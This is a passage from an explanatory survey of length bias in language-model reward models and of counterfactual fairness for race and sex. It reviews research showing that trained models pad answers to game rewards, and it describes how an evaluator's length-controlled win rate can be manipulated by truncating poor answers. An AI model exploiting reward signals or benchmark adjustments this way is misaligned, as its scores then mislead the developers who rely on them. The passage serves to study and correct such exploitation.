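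A more precise instruction can reduce the ambiguity. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) uses separate prompts for long answers full of trivial details and for answers that explore the main question in depth. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that changing the instruction changes the attribute. They advise researchers to read the rewrites and refine the prompt, but they have no objective standard for when a rewrite is good enough.

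Researchers can use other language models to check the rewrites. For *RewardExplainer* (2026), two models scored each edit from 1 to 10 on how well it changed the target and preserved the rest, although one of them had also written the edits. Such scores help only if the judges are told what should stay the same. Adding a fact to an answer might be a good edit if the goal is more detail, but not if the goal is padding.

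*LIBERTy* (2026) raises a different objection. People and language models often agree about how a text would look if one thing had been different, because both tend to make small edits. LIBERTy instead changes a cause in a known process that generates texts and observes the result. Explanations based on language models' edits did poorly by this standard. An answer may be long, for example, because its writer knew a lot about the subject. Adding words to a short answer doesn't show what a more knowledgeable person would have written, though it can still show how a reward model responds to those particular words.

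### Holding part of quality fixed

Maths allows a more limited but clearer test, because we can lengthen a solution and check that its answer is still correct. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared correct solutions to school maths problems with incorrect ones of similar length. A language model then made the correct solutions more verbose, increasing their average length from 171 to 477 words.

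An older reward model did no better than chance at ordinary lengths, but it usually scored the correct solution higher when that solution was verbose. Several newer models did the opposite, more often scoring a concise wrong solution above a verbose correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to prevent a preference for verbose answers. Fein and colleagues rewrote each solution only once, so other changes in wording may have contributed to these results, but changes in correctness did not.

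For other kinds of writing, quality is harder to hold fixed. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better documents were usually longer. For 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the lower-quality document to reverse which document in each pair was longer.

By one estimate, about 66% of the original preference for better documents was associated with length. To illustrate the calculation, suppose lawyers chose the better document 10 percentage points more often than chance when it was longer, and 3 points less often than chance when it was shorter. If length helps in the first case as much as it hurts in the second, it accounts for half of the 13-point difference, or 6.5 of the original 10 points.

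The calculation assumes that the effects of all other differences between the documents stay the same, but a longer regenerated document may also cover more issues. Yang and colleagues caution against calling their result a length bias, because good legal work may need extra space for unusual cases and careful reasoning. If so, even a perfect rewriter may be unable to produce a much shorter document that is equally good.

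## What do corrections for length remove?

Developers can reduce the effect of length on a score by changing the preference data, the way they train a reward model, the finished reward model, or the test they use to compare language models. Each correction depends on an assumption about how much of the link between length and score comes from length itself. If that assumption is wrong, the correction may penalise answers for the useful detail that made them long.

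### How much of the improvement was length?

When Singhal and colleagues trained a language model on general questions, only 2% of its gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. The share was 27% for synthetic conversations and 53% for technical questions. The model's technical answers were already close to the maximum length before this training, so it could gain little by lengthening them.

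They then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

R = 1 − |length / target length − 1|.

Language models, used in place of human judges, compared the new answers with the original model's. When length was the only reward in training, the new answers won 56% of comparisons for general questions, 59% for technical questions and 64% for conversations. Training with learned reward models did about as well, with win rates of 58%, 58% and 63%.

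Length alone doesn't explain these wins, because the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a penalty for departing from the original model discouraged repetition, so the trained model had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target length. If so, training on length also changed the content.

In another experiment, they discarded preference pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference, then trained new reward models on the balanced data.

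| Preferences | Correlation of length and score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.72 → −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% |
| Technical questions | 0.55 → −0.09 | 70% → 61.9% |
| Artificial conversations | 0.67 → 0.62 | 80% → 73.1% |

Accuracy here means agreement with recorded preferences, which favour longer answers, so a drop doesn't prove that the reward model became worse at judging quality. A language model trained with the balanced reward model answered technical questions in 148 tokens on average, compared with 257 for one trained with the ordinary reward model. The simulated judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time, but for conversations they preferred the answers from the model trained with the ordinary reward model.

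### Comparing language models at equal length

AlpacaEval is a test in which a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The share it prefers is the model's win rate. Because the judge tends to favour longer answers, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit this regression to the judge's choices:

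P(model wins) = logistic[θ + φ tanh(*d*/*s*) + ψγ].

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, *d* is the difference in length, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and γ is the difficulty of the instruction. The coefficients φ and ψ measure how much length and difficulty matter for this model. The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences in length. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. This estimates the controlled direct effect of switching models, with the difference in length fixed at zero.

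The adjustment made the test harder to manipulate. Prompting the baseline model to be concise or verbose moved its ordinary win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its adjusted win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Some gain from length still remains. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29% by asking for different lengths.

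The estimate is correct only if the regression has the right form and includes everything that affects both length and the judge's preference. For example, a model might write more when it knows more about a subject. The regression would then count some of the benefit of that knowledge as an effect of length, and the adjustment would remove that part of the benefit.

Dubois and colleagues show how someone could exploit this. They cut most of a model's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the rest and about as long as the baseline's. Nearly all the bad answers were now short, so the regression could attribute their poor results to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted one was 25.9%. Adding a penalty that keeps φ small reduced it to 12.2%, because the regression then attributes poor results to the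 model's quality first. The data fit both explanations, as they did for the two drugs that doctors always gave together, so the result depends on the software's rule for choosing between them.

### Removing quality along with length

A short calculation shows what happens when we force a score to be uncorrelated with length. Let Q be an answer's quality and L its length, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be their correlation. Suppose a reward model's score is

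R = Q + *b*L,

so *b* is the effect of padding an answer by one standard deviation. Among ordinary answers, quality rises by ρ on average for each unit of length, so the score rises by *b* + ρ. Subtracting this average rise gives

R′ = Q + *b*L − (*b* + ρ)L = Q − ρL.

The new score is uncorrelated with length, but padding lowers it by ρ per unit, whatever the value of *b*. The table shows three reward models with ρ = 0.6.

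| Padding effect before correction | Average rise in score with length | Padding effect after correction |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The model in the second row measured quality perfectly before the correction. Afterwards, an answer one standard deviation better and two standard deviations longer than average scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is below average. The correlation between score and quality falls from 1 to √(1 − ρ²) = 0.8, and with ρ = 0.9 it would fall to 0.44. The model in the third row already penalises length, but an auditor who checked only its correlation with length would find nothing wrong.

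If a reward model favours padding, the correction makes its score a better guide to the quality of ordinary answers only when *b* is above about 2.1, meaning that length counts more than twice as much as quality. Subtracting *b*L alone would always give the right score, but to learn *b* we need to vary length while holding quality fixed, because we can't learn it from the correlation between length and score.

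At a correlation of 1, R′ is zero for every answer. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for preference data. If quality and a superficial feature such as length are perfectly correlated, a model in which only quality affects preferences fits the data exactly as well as one in which both do.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) uses a simulation to show what an assumption can add. In the simulation, a hidden variable, user engagement, increases both the content and the length of answers. People's preference is twice the content plus noise, so length has no effect on it. The reward model receives the length but only a noisy measure of content.

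An ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53. If two answers have the same measured content, the longer one probably has more actual content, so length helps to predict preferences. But with this weight, a language model could gain 0.53 points for each unit of padding.

Fokoué corrects this by removing whatever length can predict from both preference and measured content, estimating content's weight from what remains, and leaving length out of the reward. In a linear model, content gets the same weight as in the ordinary regression, so the only change is that length no longer counts. Dropping length is correct here because the simulation gave it no effect. But if all the variables are normally distributed, the same data could come from people who do reward length, with a weight of 0.53, and dropping it would then be a mistake.

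### Training a reward model to ignore length

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. Their sum has to predict people's preferences. Training also minimises

|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length),

which pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards 0 and the length score's towards 1. A further penalty keeps the two outputs from using the same direction in the network's final layer. Developers then discard the length score and use only r_Q. The method assumes that whatever is uncorrelated with length is quality, so it can remove useful detail in the same way as the linear correction.

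In one test, people had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the pairs. Correcting for length lowered the correlation between reward and length to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

| Accuracy when people preferred | Ordinary reward model | Quality score only |
|---|---|---|
| The longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| The shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

These figures imply that the quality score is still higher for the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. This is possible because the correlation pools answers to different questions, so a score can be uncorrelated with length overall and still tend to be higher for the longer of two answers to the same question.

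Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a stricter goal. The reward should stay the same if an answer's length had been different, along with only those features that length influences. Testing this directly would require pairs of such answers, which they consider very hard to make. They therefore divide answers into groups by length and penalise differences between the groups' rewards:

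loss = preference loss + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′).

P_m is the distribution of rewards in group *m*, the sum covers all pairs of groups, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how much two distributions differ. Equal distributions are necessary but not sufficient for their goal under the causal diagram they assume. The diagram doesn't allow for a common cause such as a writer's expertise, which can make an answer both longer and better.

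A second version compares the groups once among preferred answers and once among rejected ones. Long answers can then score higher on average if people preferred them more often. In the length experiment, both versions gave better win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty, and a larger λ ranked shorter answers higher.

Wang and colleagues also tested the method on reviews in which certain topics were linked to positive opinions. The second version, which is the strongest correction, raised accuracy on one dataset and lowered it on another. For restaurant reviews that mentioned price, it reduced the bias and raised accuracy to 99%. For film reviews that mentioned music, it reduced the measured bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 74% to 56%. The first version reduced the bias in the film reviews only to 9.5 but raised accuracy to 88%.

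Liu and colleagues change the training data instead. They pair questions with answers to other questions and add these labels:

- An answer written for the question beats an answer written for another question.
- Two answers written for other questions tie.

A long off-topic answer now loses to a short relevant one, so length alone no longer predicts the winner. An earlier, simpler version of this idea, tried by Singhal and colleagues, cut the correlation with length for general questions from 0.72 to 0.35 and slightly raised accuracy. In the later experiment, accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The length-controlled win rate of a language model trained with the reward model's judgements rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

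Liu and colleagues argue that training on the added pairs removes any effect of features that don't depend on the question. But the original pairs are still in the data, so a reward model could fit every label by rewarding length only in relevant answers. That would preserve useful detail but also reward relevant padding.

### When training changes what answers look like

In the linear calculation, correcting for length improved the ranking of ordinary answers only when the padding effect was very large. That seems to be a reason to leave most reward models uncorrected if they only rank ordinary answers. But a language model trained on a reward learns to write whatever scores well, and adding words is easier than adding quality. If padding raises the reward, the model can produce long, uninformative answers, even if such answers were rare in the preference data. Training then moves the model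 outside the support of that data, where the correlation between length and quality no longer holds.

Suppose a language model pads its answers by three standard deviations without improving them. If each standard deviation of padding adds 0.4 to the reward, the reward rises by 1.2. The corrected score falls by 1.8 instead, so the correction removes the incentive to pad. But it also creates an incentive to cut useful material, because shortening an answer by one standard deviation raises the corrected score by 0.6, which outweighs a 0.5 loss in quality.

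Evidence that models leave the data comes from Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats

r = β log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

as the answer's reward, where π is the probability of the answer under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β controls how far the two can diverge.

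In one dataset of conversations, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. After DPO, the model's own answers were about twice as long. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the original data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward on the model's own answers.

Part of that relation may come from the formula. The reward is a sum of one term per token, and these terms are positive on average for text the trained model writes itself. Longer answers therefore tend to have higher rewards, even if the model hasn't learned a preference for length. The increase in the length of the model's answers doesn't depend on this formula.

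Park and colleagues add a length term to the probability that training tries to match:

P(preferred beats rejected) = logistic[r₁ − r₂ + α(n₁ − n₂)],

where answer 1 is the preferred one, answer 2 is the rejected one, and n₁ and n₂ are their lengths in tokens. If the preferred answer is longer, the length term already explains part of the preference, so training increases the answer's probability by less. The result is equivalent to training on a reward with α points subtracted per token. The method assumes that a token deserves the same deduction in every answer, and developers choose α by hand.

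With this penalty, answers stayed much closer to their original length. At similar lengths, win rates were close to 20% higher than with standard DPO on the conversations and 15% higher on a summarising task. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) later changed how DPO calculates an answer's probability, which shortened outputs by 10% to 40%.

Even with a strong penalty, length and reward were still positively correlated on the models' own answers, although the correlation was negative on the original data. A correction that looks sufficient, or even excessive, on the training data may not work on what the model writes later.

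### Correcting a finished reward model

Some corrections need no retraining. A *length penalty* subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each character. *Locally weighted regression* estimates the average reward for answers of about the same length and subtracts that average from each answer's reward. Like the linear correction, this treats everything length predicts about the reward as bias.

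Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared these methods with their own. They look for units in the reward model whose activity is strongly correlated with length or with one of four other features: paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the question. For every answer, they set these units to their median activity *m*\* and compare

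R(answer 1, *m*\*) − R(answer 2, *m*\*).

This is meant to be a controlled direct effect, with the reward model's representation of style held fixed. It assumes that the selected units encode only style. A unit that responds to useful detail will also correlate with length, so the method may hold that unit fixed too.

Two reward models, GRM and FsfairX, were tested on a benchmark in which the better answer sometimes has the more elaborate style and sometimes the plainer one. A reward model unaffected by style would do equally well in both cases.

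| Reward model and correction | Accuracy, better answer more elaborate | Accuracy, better answer plainer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM, regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM, medians | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
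| FsfairX, regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, medians | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Regression almost removed the gap for GRM, but for FsfairX it turned a 39-point advantage for elaborate answers into a 20-point advantage for plain ones. This reversal is not visible in FsfairX's overall accuracy. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their own method avoids such losses, but it also left most of the original gap.

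Fein and colleagues use verbose and concise versions of correct maths solutions to find the direction to remove. They subtract the average internal state for concise solutions from the average for verbose ones and scale the difference to a length of 1. If **p** is this direction and **h** is the reward model's state for a new answer, the corrected state is

**h**′ = **h** − (**p**·**h**)**p**.

The correction sets the answer's position along the direction **p** to zero. The method finds **p** while holding the question and the correctness of the solution fixed, but verbose solutions may also explain more, so **p** may include the effect of explanation. The method also assumes that a single direction captures most of the effect of length.

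The corrections are meant to stop verbosity from changing the reward when correctness is the same, which doesn't require zero correlation between length and reward. On a varied set of answers, the older reward model's rank correlation between the two fell from 0.61 to 0.07 after correction. For Skywork-Llama-8B, a newer model that had penalised correct but verbose solutions, it rose from 0.267 to 0.305. That rise is a failure if the goal is zero correlation, but removing an excessive penalty on length also raises the correlation in the linear example, because longer answers are better on average.

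### Do corrected rewards lead to better answers?

Shinoda and colleagues also used each reward model to choose training examples for two language models. The length penalty and regression raised the length-controlled win rate in all eight comparisons, but lowered the ordinary win rate in seven. In the most extreme case, the length penalty made answers 28% shorter, raised the length-controlled rate from 37.5% to 44.5%, and lowered the ordinary rate from 47.5% to 40.2%.

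The median method raised the length-controlled win rate in all four comparisons and the ordinary win rate in three, without making answers much shorter. Neither rate is conclusive evidence that the answers improved, because the ordinary rate includes the judge's preference for length and the length-controlled rate may remove the benefit of useful detail.

Maths again provides a clearer test. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, studied *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution. These models gave higher scores to steps that the researchers had lengthened by repetition or wordy rewriting without changing their logic. The corrected score is

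r\* = rσ(b) − cσ(b) − αℓ,

where r is the original score, ℓ is the step's length, σ is the logistic function, and c and α are constants. A second network calculates b from a noisy version of the step. The researchers train b to be strongly correlated with length and r to be weakly correlated with it. They assume that the noise hides the step's meaning but leaves signs of its verbosity. The first two terms equal (r − c)σ(b), so b changes how far a score lies from c and doesn't simply subtract a bonus for length.

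A language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose one. When Llama-3-70B wrote solutions to 500 competition problems, the correction raised accuracy from 44.8% to 49.2% and reduced the average length of the chosen solutions from 556 to 313. A simple length penalty shortened the chosen solutions without changing accuracy, while locally weighted regression reduced accuracy to 39.0%. When a smaller model wrote solutions to the same problems, Zheng and colleagues found that the correction raised accuracy only from 37.0% to 37.2%.

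Fein and colleagues ran a similar test in which reward models chose among 64 solutions to each school maths problem. They measured the correlation between length and reward separately for each question, and their correction reduced its average strength from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. They add that such trade-offs are harder to measure in open-ended writing, which has no answer key to show whether a shorter answer has lost something important.

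## What would it mean for the same person to have a different race or sex?

A correction for length can remove the useful detail that made an answer long. Fairness researchers face a similar problem with race and sex. A law school might leave race out of the model that predicts applicants' grades, but the model may still use test scores that racial inequality has affected. To judge whether a prediction is fair, we could ask what the model would have predicted if the same applicant had been of a different race, but we would have to decide which of the applicant's other features would also have been different.

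### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, count a prediction as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other recorded features and Ŷ the prediction. U stands for background factors, which affect the recorded features but which nothing in the causal model affects. A predictor is *counterfactually fair* if

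P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y, every alternative group a′, and all values of x and a. Ŷ[A←a′] is the prediction that results when an intervention sets A to a′. Both sides describe someone whose actual group is a and whose actual features are x, because those facts are our evidence about that person's background factors.

The definition applies to individuals because averages can hide unfairness. If changing race raised half of a model's predictions and lowered the other half by the same amount, the average would stay the same even though every prediction depended on race.

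The calculation has three steps:

1. *Abduction*: infer the person's background factors from their actual group and features.
2. *Action*: set the attribute to its new value and leave the other equations alone.
3. *Prediction*: keep the background factors the same, recalculate every feature that the attribute affects, and then recalculate the prediction.

Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They wanted to predict first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades (GPA) and entrance test scores (LSAT). In one of their causal models, a student's GPA is the sum of a constant, an effect of race, an effect of sex and a remainder specific to that student. The LSAT score has the same form.

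To illustrate the steps with invented numbers, suppose applicants in group 1 average a GPA of 3.0 and a test score of 32, applicants in group 2 average 3.2 and 37, and group membership causes the whole difference. One applicant from group 1 has a GPA of 3.4 and a score of 36.

1. The applicant's remainders are 0.4 for GPA and 4 for the test.
2. We change the group from 1 to 2.
3. The applicant's GPA becomes 3.2 + 0.4 = 3.6, and the score becomes 37 + 4 = 41.

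A model that predicts grades from the two remainders is counterfactually fair here, because the remainders don't change.

### Which features stay fixed?

This calculation holds fixed only the factors that the attribute doesn't affect, so the applicant's GPA and test score both rise. Changing only the group entry on the form is a different intervention, and it can lead to the opposite verdict. The table compares the two interventions for a model that adds GPA to a tenth of the test score, and for one that first subtracts the group's average from each.

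| Predictor | Actual applicant | Only the group entry changed | Group changed and features recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw GPA and score | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| GPA and score minus group averages | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The first model never uses the group, so changing that entry has no effect, but the model isn't counterfactually fair. The second model uses the group and is counterfactually fair.

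The middle column of figures also describes a different person. Someone in group 2 with a GPA of 3.4 and a score of 36 has remainders of 0.2 and −1, so under this causal model they did worse on the test than the average for their group. Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, makes the general point in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that the same person will not usually have the same features in both groups. A comparison at fixed features is therefore a comparison between different people.

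A fair predictor may therefore need to use the protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. People of one race also like red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else, so pricing by colour alone overcharges them. In a linear version, a regression on both colour and race is counterfactually fair, because its coefficient for race cancels the part of colour that race explains. This fails if race or colour itself affects accidents.

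For the law schools, Kusner and colleagues thought that race and sex had biased GPA, LSAT scores and first-year grades, so they couldn't use any recorded feature directly. They tried using the remainders, and also tried a model in which one hidden factor, "knowledge", affects all three results and is independent of race and sex.

| Information used to predict first-year grades | Typical error (root mean square) |
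|---|---|
| GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Remainders of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors were slightly less accurate, but the grades they predicted may themselves be biased. To check the two unfair predictors, the researchers simulated students from the knowledge model and changed their race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions, but changing sex barely did, because sex had only a weak effect in the fitted model. This test shows how the predictors behave if the knowledge model is right, but not whether it is right.

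### What no experiment can settle

The invented example assumed that the applicant kept a remainder of 4 points after changing group. Suppose instead that each person has one score they would get in group 1 and another they would get in group 2, with correlation ρ between the two. If the scores are normally distributed and equally spread in both groups, the applicant's expected score in group 2 is 37 + 4ρ, which is 41 points if ρ is 1 and 39 if ρ is 0.5.

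Nobody takes the test as a member of both groups, so no data can reveal ρ. Even an ideal experiment that assigned people to groups at random would show only the average and spread of the scores in each group. Silva uses an example like this to refute the claim that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to *demographic parity*, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Subtracting the group average from each score gives demographic parity whatever ρ is, but it gives counterfactual fairness only if ρ is 1.

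Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions are generally impossible to falsify, and regard them as provisional conjectures. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, describes a method by Chris Russell and colleagues that depends on them less by making a predictor approximately fair under several causal models at once.

Suppose group membership accounts for the whole 5-point gap in test scores under one causal model, but for only 3 points under another, with the other 2 due to differences in who applied. Adding 5 points to every score from group 1 is exactly right under the first model but 2 points too much under the second. Adding 4 points is wrong by 1 point under either. Kilbertus also developed tools that show how unfair a predictor could become if the causal model omits a common cause of limited strength. These methods help when researchers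 disagree about the size or direction of effects, but they can't correct an error that every model shares.

### Which paths are unfair?

Some effects of a protected attribute may be acceptable. *Path-specific* versions of counterfactual fairness require someone to decide which causal paths from the attribute are unfair. If F stands for the features that lie on no unfair path, and f for their actual values, the condition becomes

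P(Ŷ[A←a′, F←f] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a, F←f] = y | X = x, A = a).

We change the attribute, hold F at its actual value and recalculate only the other features.

The invented university admits 60% of applicants in mathematics and 20% in history, regardless of sex, and three quarters of the men but one quarter of the women choose mathematics. A woman who applied to history had a 20% chance of admission, but as a man she might have applied to mathematics. If every woman who chose mathematics would also have chosen it as a man, then two thirds of the women who chose history would have chosen mathematics as men. On average, the women who chose history would have had a 47% chance of admission as men.

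The admission rule is therefore unfair by the original definition. If we decide that the path through department choice is acceptable, we hold the department fixed. The chance of admission is then 20% either way, and the rule is fair.

Kusner and colleagues take the second view of the real Berkeley admissions. They treat the choice of department as under the applicant's control, even though cultural background may have influenced it. Someone who thinks that schools wrongly steered girls away from mathematics would call the same path unfair, and the admission records can't settle the disagreement.

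Choosing which attributes to protect is also a value judgement. Suppose a diagram shows a mother's race as a cause of her child's race. If only the child's race is on the list of protected attributes, a predictor can use the mother's race and still be counterfactually fair, because changing the child's race doesn't change the mother's. Kusner and colleagues would blame the list, which they say should normally include the mother's race too. Silva adds that the definition of counterfactual fairness doesn't require this, and that no automated procedure should decide what to protect.

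Counterfactual fairness can be too strict in requiring that an attribute have no effect on a prediction. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (Beigang, 2020) gives the example of a severe visual impairment, which makes driving accidents more likely. It seems fair for a licensing authority to take driving ability into account, but its predictions would then fail counterfactual fairness. Beigang proposes that an attribute's effect on the prediction should be no larger than its effect on the outcome.

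That works for the driving licence, but it would allow a bank to pass on other people's discrimination. If customers avoid shops whose owners belong to a minority, the owners' race does make them more likely to default on a loan. Beigang's rule would let the bank's predictions reflect all of that effect. Silva considers a similar case and concedes that a counterfactually fair prediction wouldn't make the loan any safer, but replies that society could share the cost of failure, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks.

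### What exactly would be different?

Kilbertus gives the example of an employer who rejects a pregnant woman's job application, and asks what it would mean for her to have been a man. It could mean that she was born male, or only that the employer perceived her as male. Kilbertus also asks whether she would still be pregnant as a man.

The three steps answer that last question, at least in a model where pregnancy depends on sex. We change her sex and then recalculate pregnancy, so she would not be pregnant. But one model might make her an expectant father and another a man without children. If she had been born male, much of her life might have been different. Kilbertus worries that we would then be comparing two vastly different people, which undermines the reason for using counterfactual fairness. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports this as a claim that the notion is "meaningless"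 in such cases, but Kilbertus's thesis makes a weaker claim.

It is also hard to say what changing a person's race would involve. As Dong explains, someone who thinks race is biological might imagine changing a girl's genes, but probably no set of gene variants identifies a race. If belonging to a race involves a particular upbringing, her upbringing would have to change as well. If race is a matter of ancestry by definition, we couldn't change her race without changing her ancestors' race. These are different interventions and may have different effects. Researchers could at least agree on the parts of total cholesterol, but Dong thinks they will probably never agree on what race consists of, and recommends not using it as a cause without first making clear what it means.

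Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that the main theories of race give counterfactual fairness little support. Racial sceptics deny that races exist, so they would see nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that historical events and power relations created racial categories, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that we can vary race separately from these. They also reject the remaining view, that race is a biological trait, as scientifically outdated.

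Their second objection is about similarity. Suppose a university rejects Nora, who is Latina, and we ask whether it would have admitted her if she had not been Latina. One philosophical tradition answers by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she isn't, but similarity is vague. For example, it seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which the button failed would be much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war.

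Causal models avoid this difficulty by keeping the background factors and all the other equations the same, instead of relying on similarity. But someone still has to choose the causal diagram, and Kasirzadeh and Smart point out that one event can depend on another in one model but not in another model. They wrongly say that counterfactual fairness assumes a person's other features stay the same. However, they also ask how we could know which features don't depend on race, and that question does apply to counterfactual fairness.

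Kasirzadeh and Smart don't reject every use of counterfactuals. They list questions developers should answer first, such as what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, what they lose by turning it into a variable, and whether their choice could harm efforts against racial injustice.

### Is department choice an effect of sex or part of it?

A more radical objection is that race and sex are not separate causes. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, criticises attempts to detect discrimination by measuring a "treatment effect of race", as if we could give different races to otherwise identical people, neighbourhoods or schools. Earlier critics mostly objected that nobody can make such a change, but Kohler-Hausmann's objection would apply even if someone could. Calling an action discriminatory both describes and condemns it,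 so finding a causal effect isn't enough to identify discrimination.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann develop the argument in the case of sex, using the Berkeley diagram. Anyone who uses such a diagram assumes *modularity*, meaning that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that we could change without changing the others. If so, we could break the link between sex and department choice, and sex would keep its meaning and its other effects.

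They think this is a mistake. In their view, part of being a woman in our society is that people expect women to be less suited to mathematics and steer them towards other subjects. If people stopped doing this, being a woman would mean something different, and it might affect admissions differently too. They compare the change to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion with its own properties.

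Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support this view with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer might reject applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That would be irrational and unkind, but it wouldn't be like sex discrimination, because attached earlobes have no wider significance. If a society regarded people with attached earlobes as unsuited to mathematics and steered them towards the humanities, rejecting them would become a serious form of discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that such social patterns make sex a category worth protecting, so we can't treat the patterns as mere effects of a bodily trait.

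How much this objection matters depends on the calculation. Changing one applicant's sex leaves society as it is, and mathematics remains a mostly male subject. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can alter such features for individuals, just as we can imagine a Catholic who never goes to Mass. They object to the general causal relations that a diagram represents. The original version of counterfactual fairness changes the applicant's department choice along with their sex, so it doesn't require us to separate the two.

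The path-specific version does require this when it holds the department fixed, so the objection applies to it more directly. Path-specific methods still start by switching a person's race at the top of a diagram and following the effects down, as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out.

Even in the original version, we start by looking for background factors, such as "knowledge", that would be the same whatever the applicant's race or sex. If an applicant's interests, habits and knowledge all developed through being treated as a woman, it isn't clear what would remain. We could still subtract the group's average GPA from the applicant's and get 0.4, but we would then be comparing the applicant with someone who holds a similar position in another group, rather than finding out what would have happened to this applicant. Checking several causal models together wouldn't help if they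 all included such a background factor.

The names researchers give these background factors can also mislead. Kusner and colleagues applied their method to 38,609 records of men whom New York police stopped in 2014, when the police arrested 12.1% of the white men and 19.8% of the black Hispanic men. They modelled arrests, searches and the use of force as effects of race and of one hidden factor, independent of race, which they labelled "criminality". This factor stands for whatever else about the men influenced the police, which may have little to do with crime. They offered the model only as an illustration, without a solid theoretical basis. Silva warns that researchers often mistake a mathematical construct for a real cause.

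### Saying which change we mean

Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for a combination of more specific interventions, such as changing the name on an application, the school someone attended or how a teacher treated them. Each may be possible separately, even if nobody could do all of them together. Kusner and colleagues also consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, because we can call unfairness real only if there are plausible causal chains from these attributes to people's outcomes.

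This answers the objection that nobody can change a person's race, but it doesn't settle which specific changes belong in the combination. Silva rightly rejects a related argument, that no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause because race has many aspects and no obvious intervention covers them all. The name on an application can have a definite effect on an employer even if "race" as a whole has none. But this doesn't refute Dong's more cautious conclusion that we should avoid treating race as a cause until someone says what they mean by it.

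*Is race a cause?* (Marcellesi, 2013) argues that we can't explain racial discrimination without treating race as a cause. In Dong's account of the argument, we imagine a society with two racial groups whose members have the same education, experience and other characteristics that might affect wages. If one group is still much less likely to get well-paid jobs, only race can explain the gap. Dong replies that race in that society would be much simpler than in ours, where racial groups differ in many ways. The example shows that some version of race could be a cause, but it may not be the version we wanted to study.

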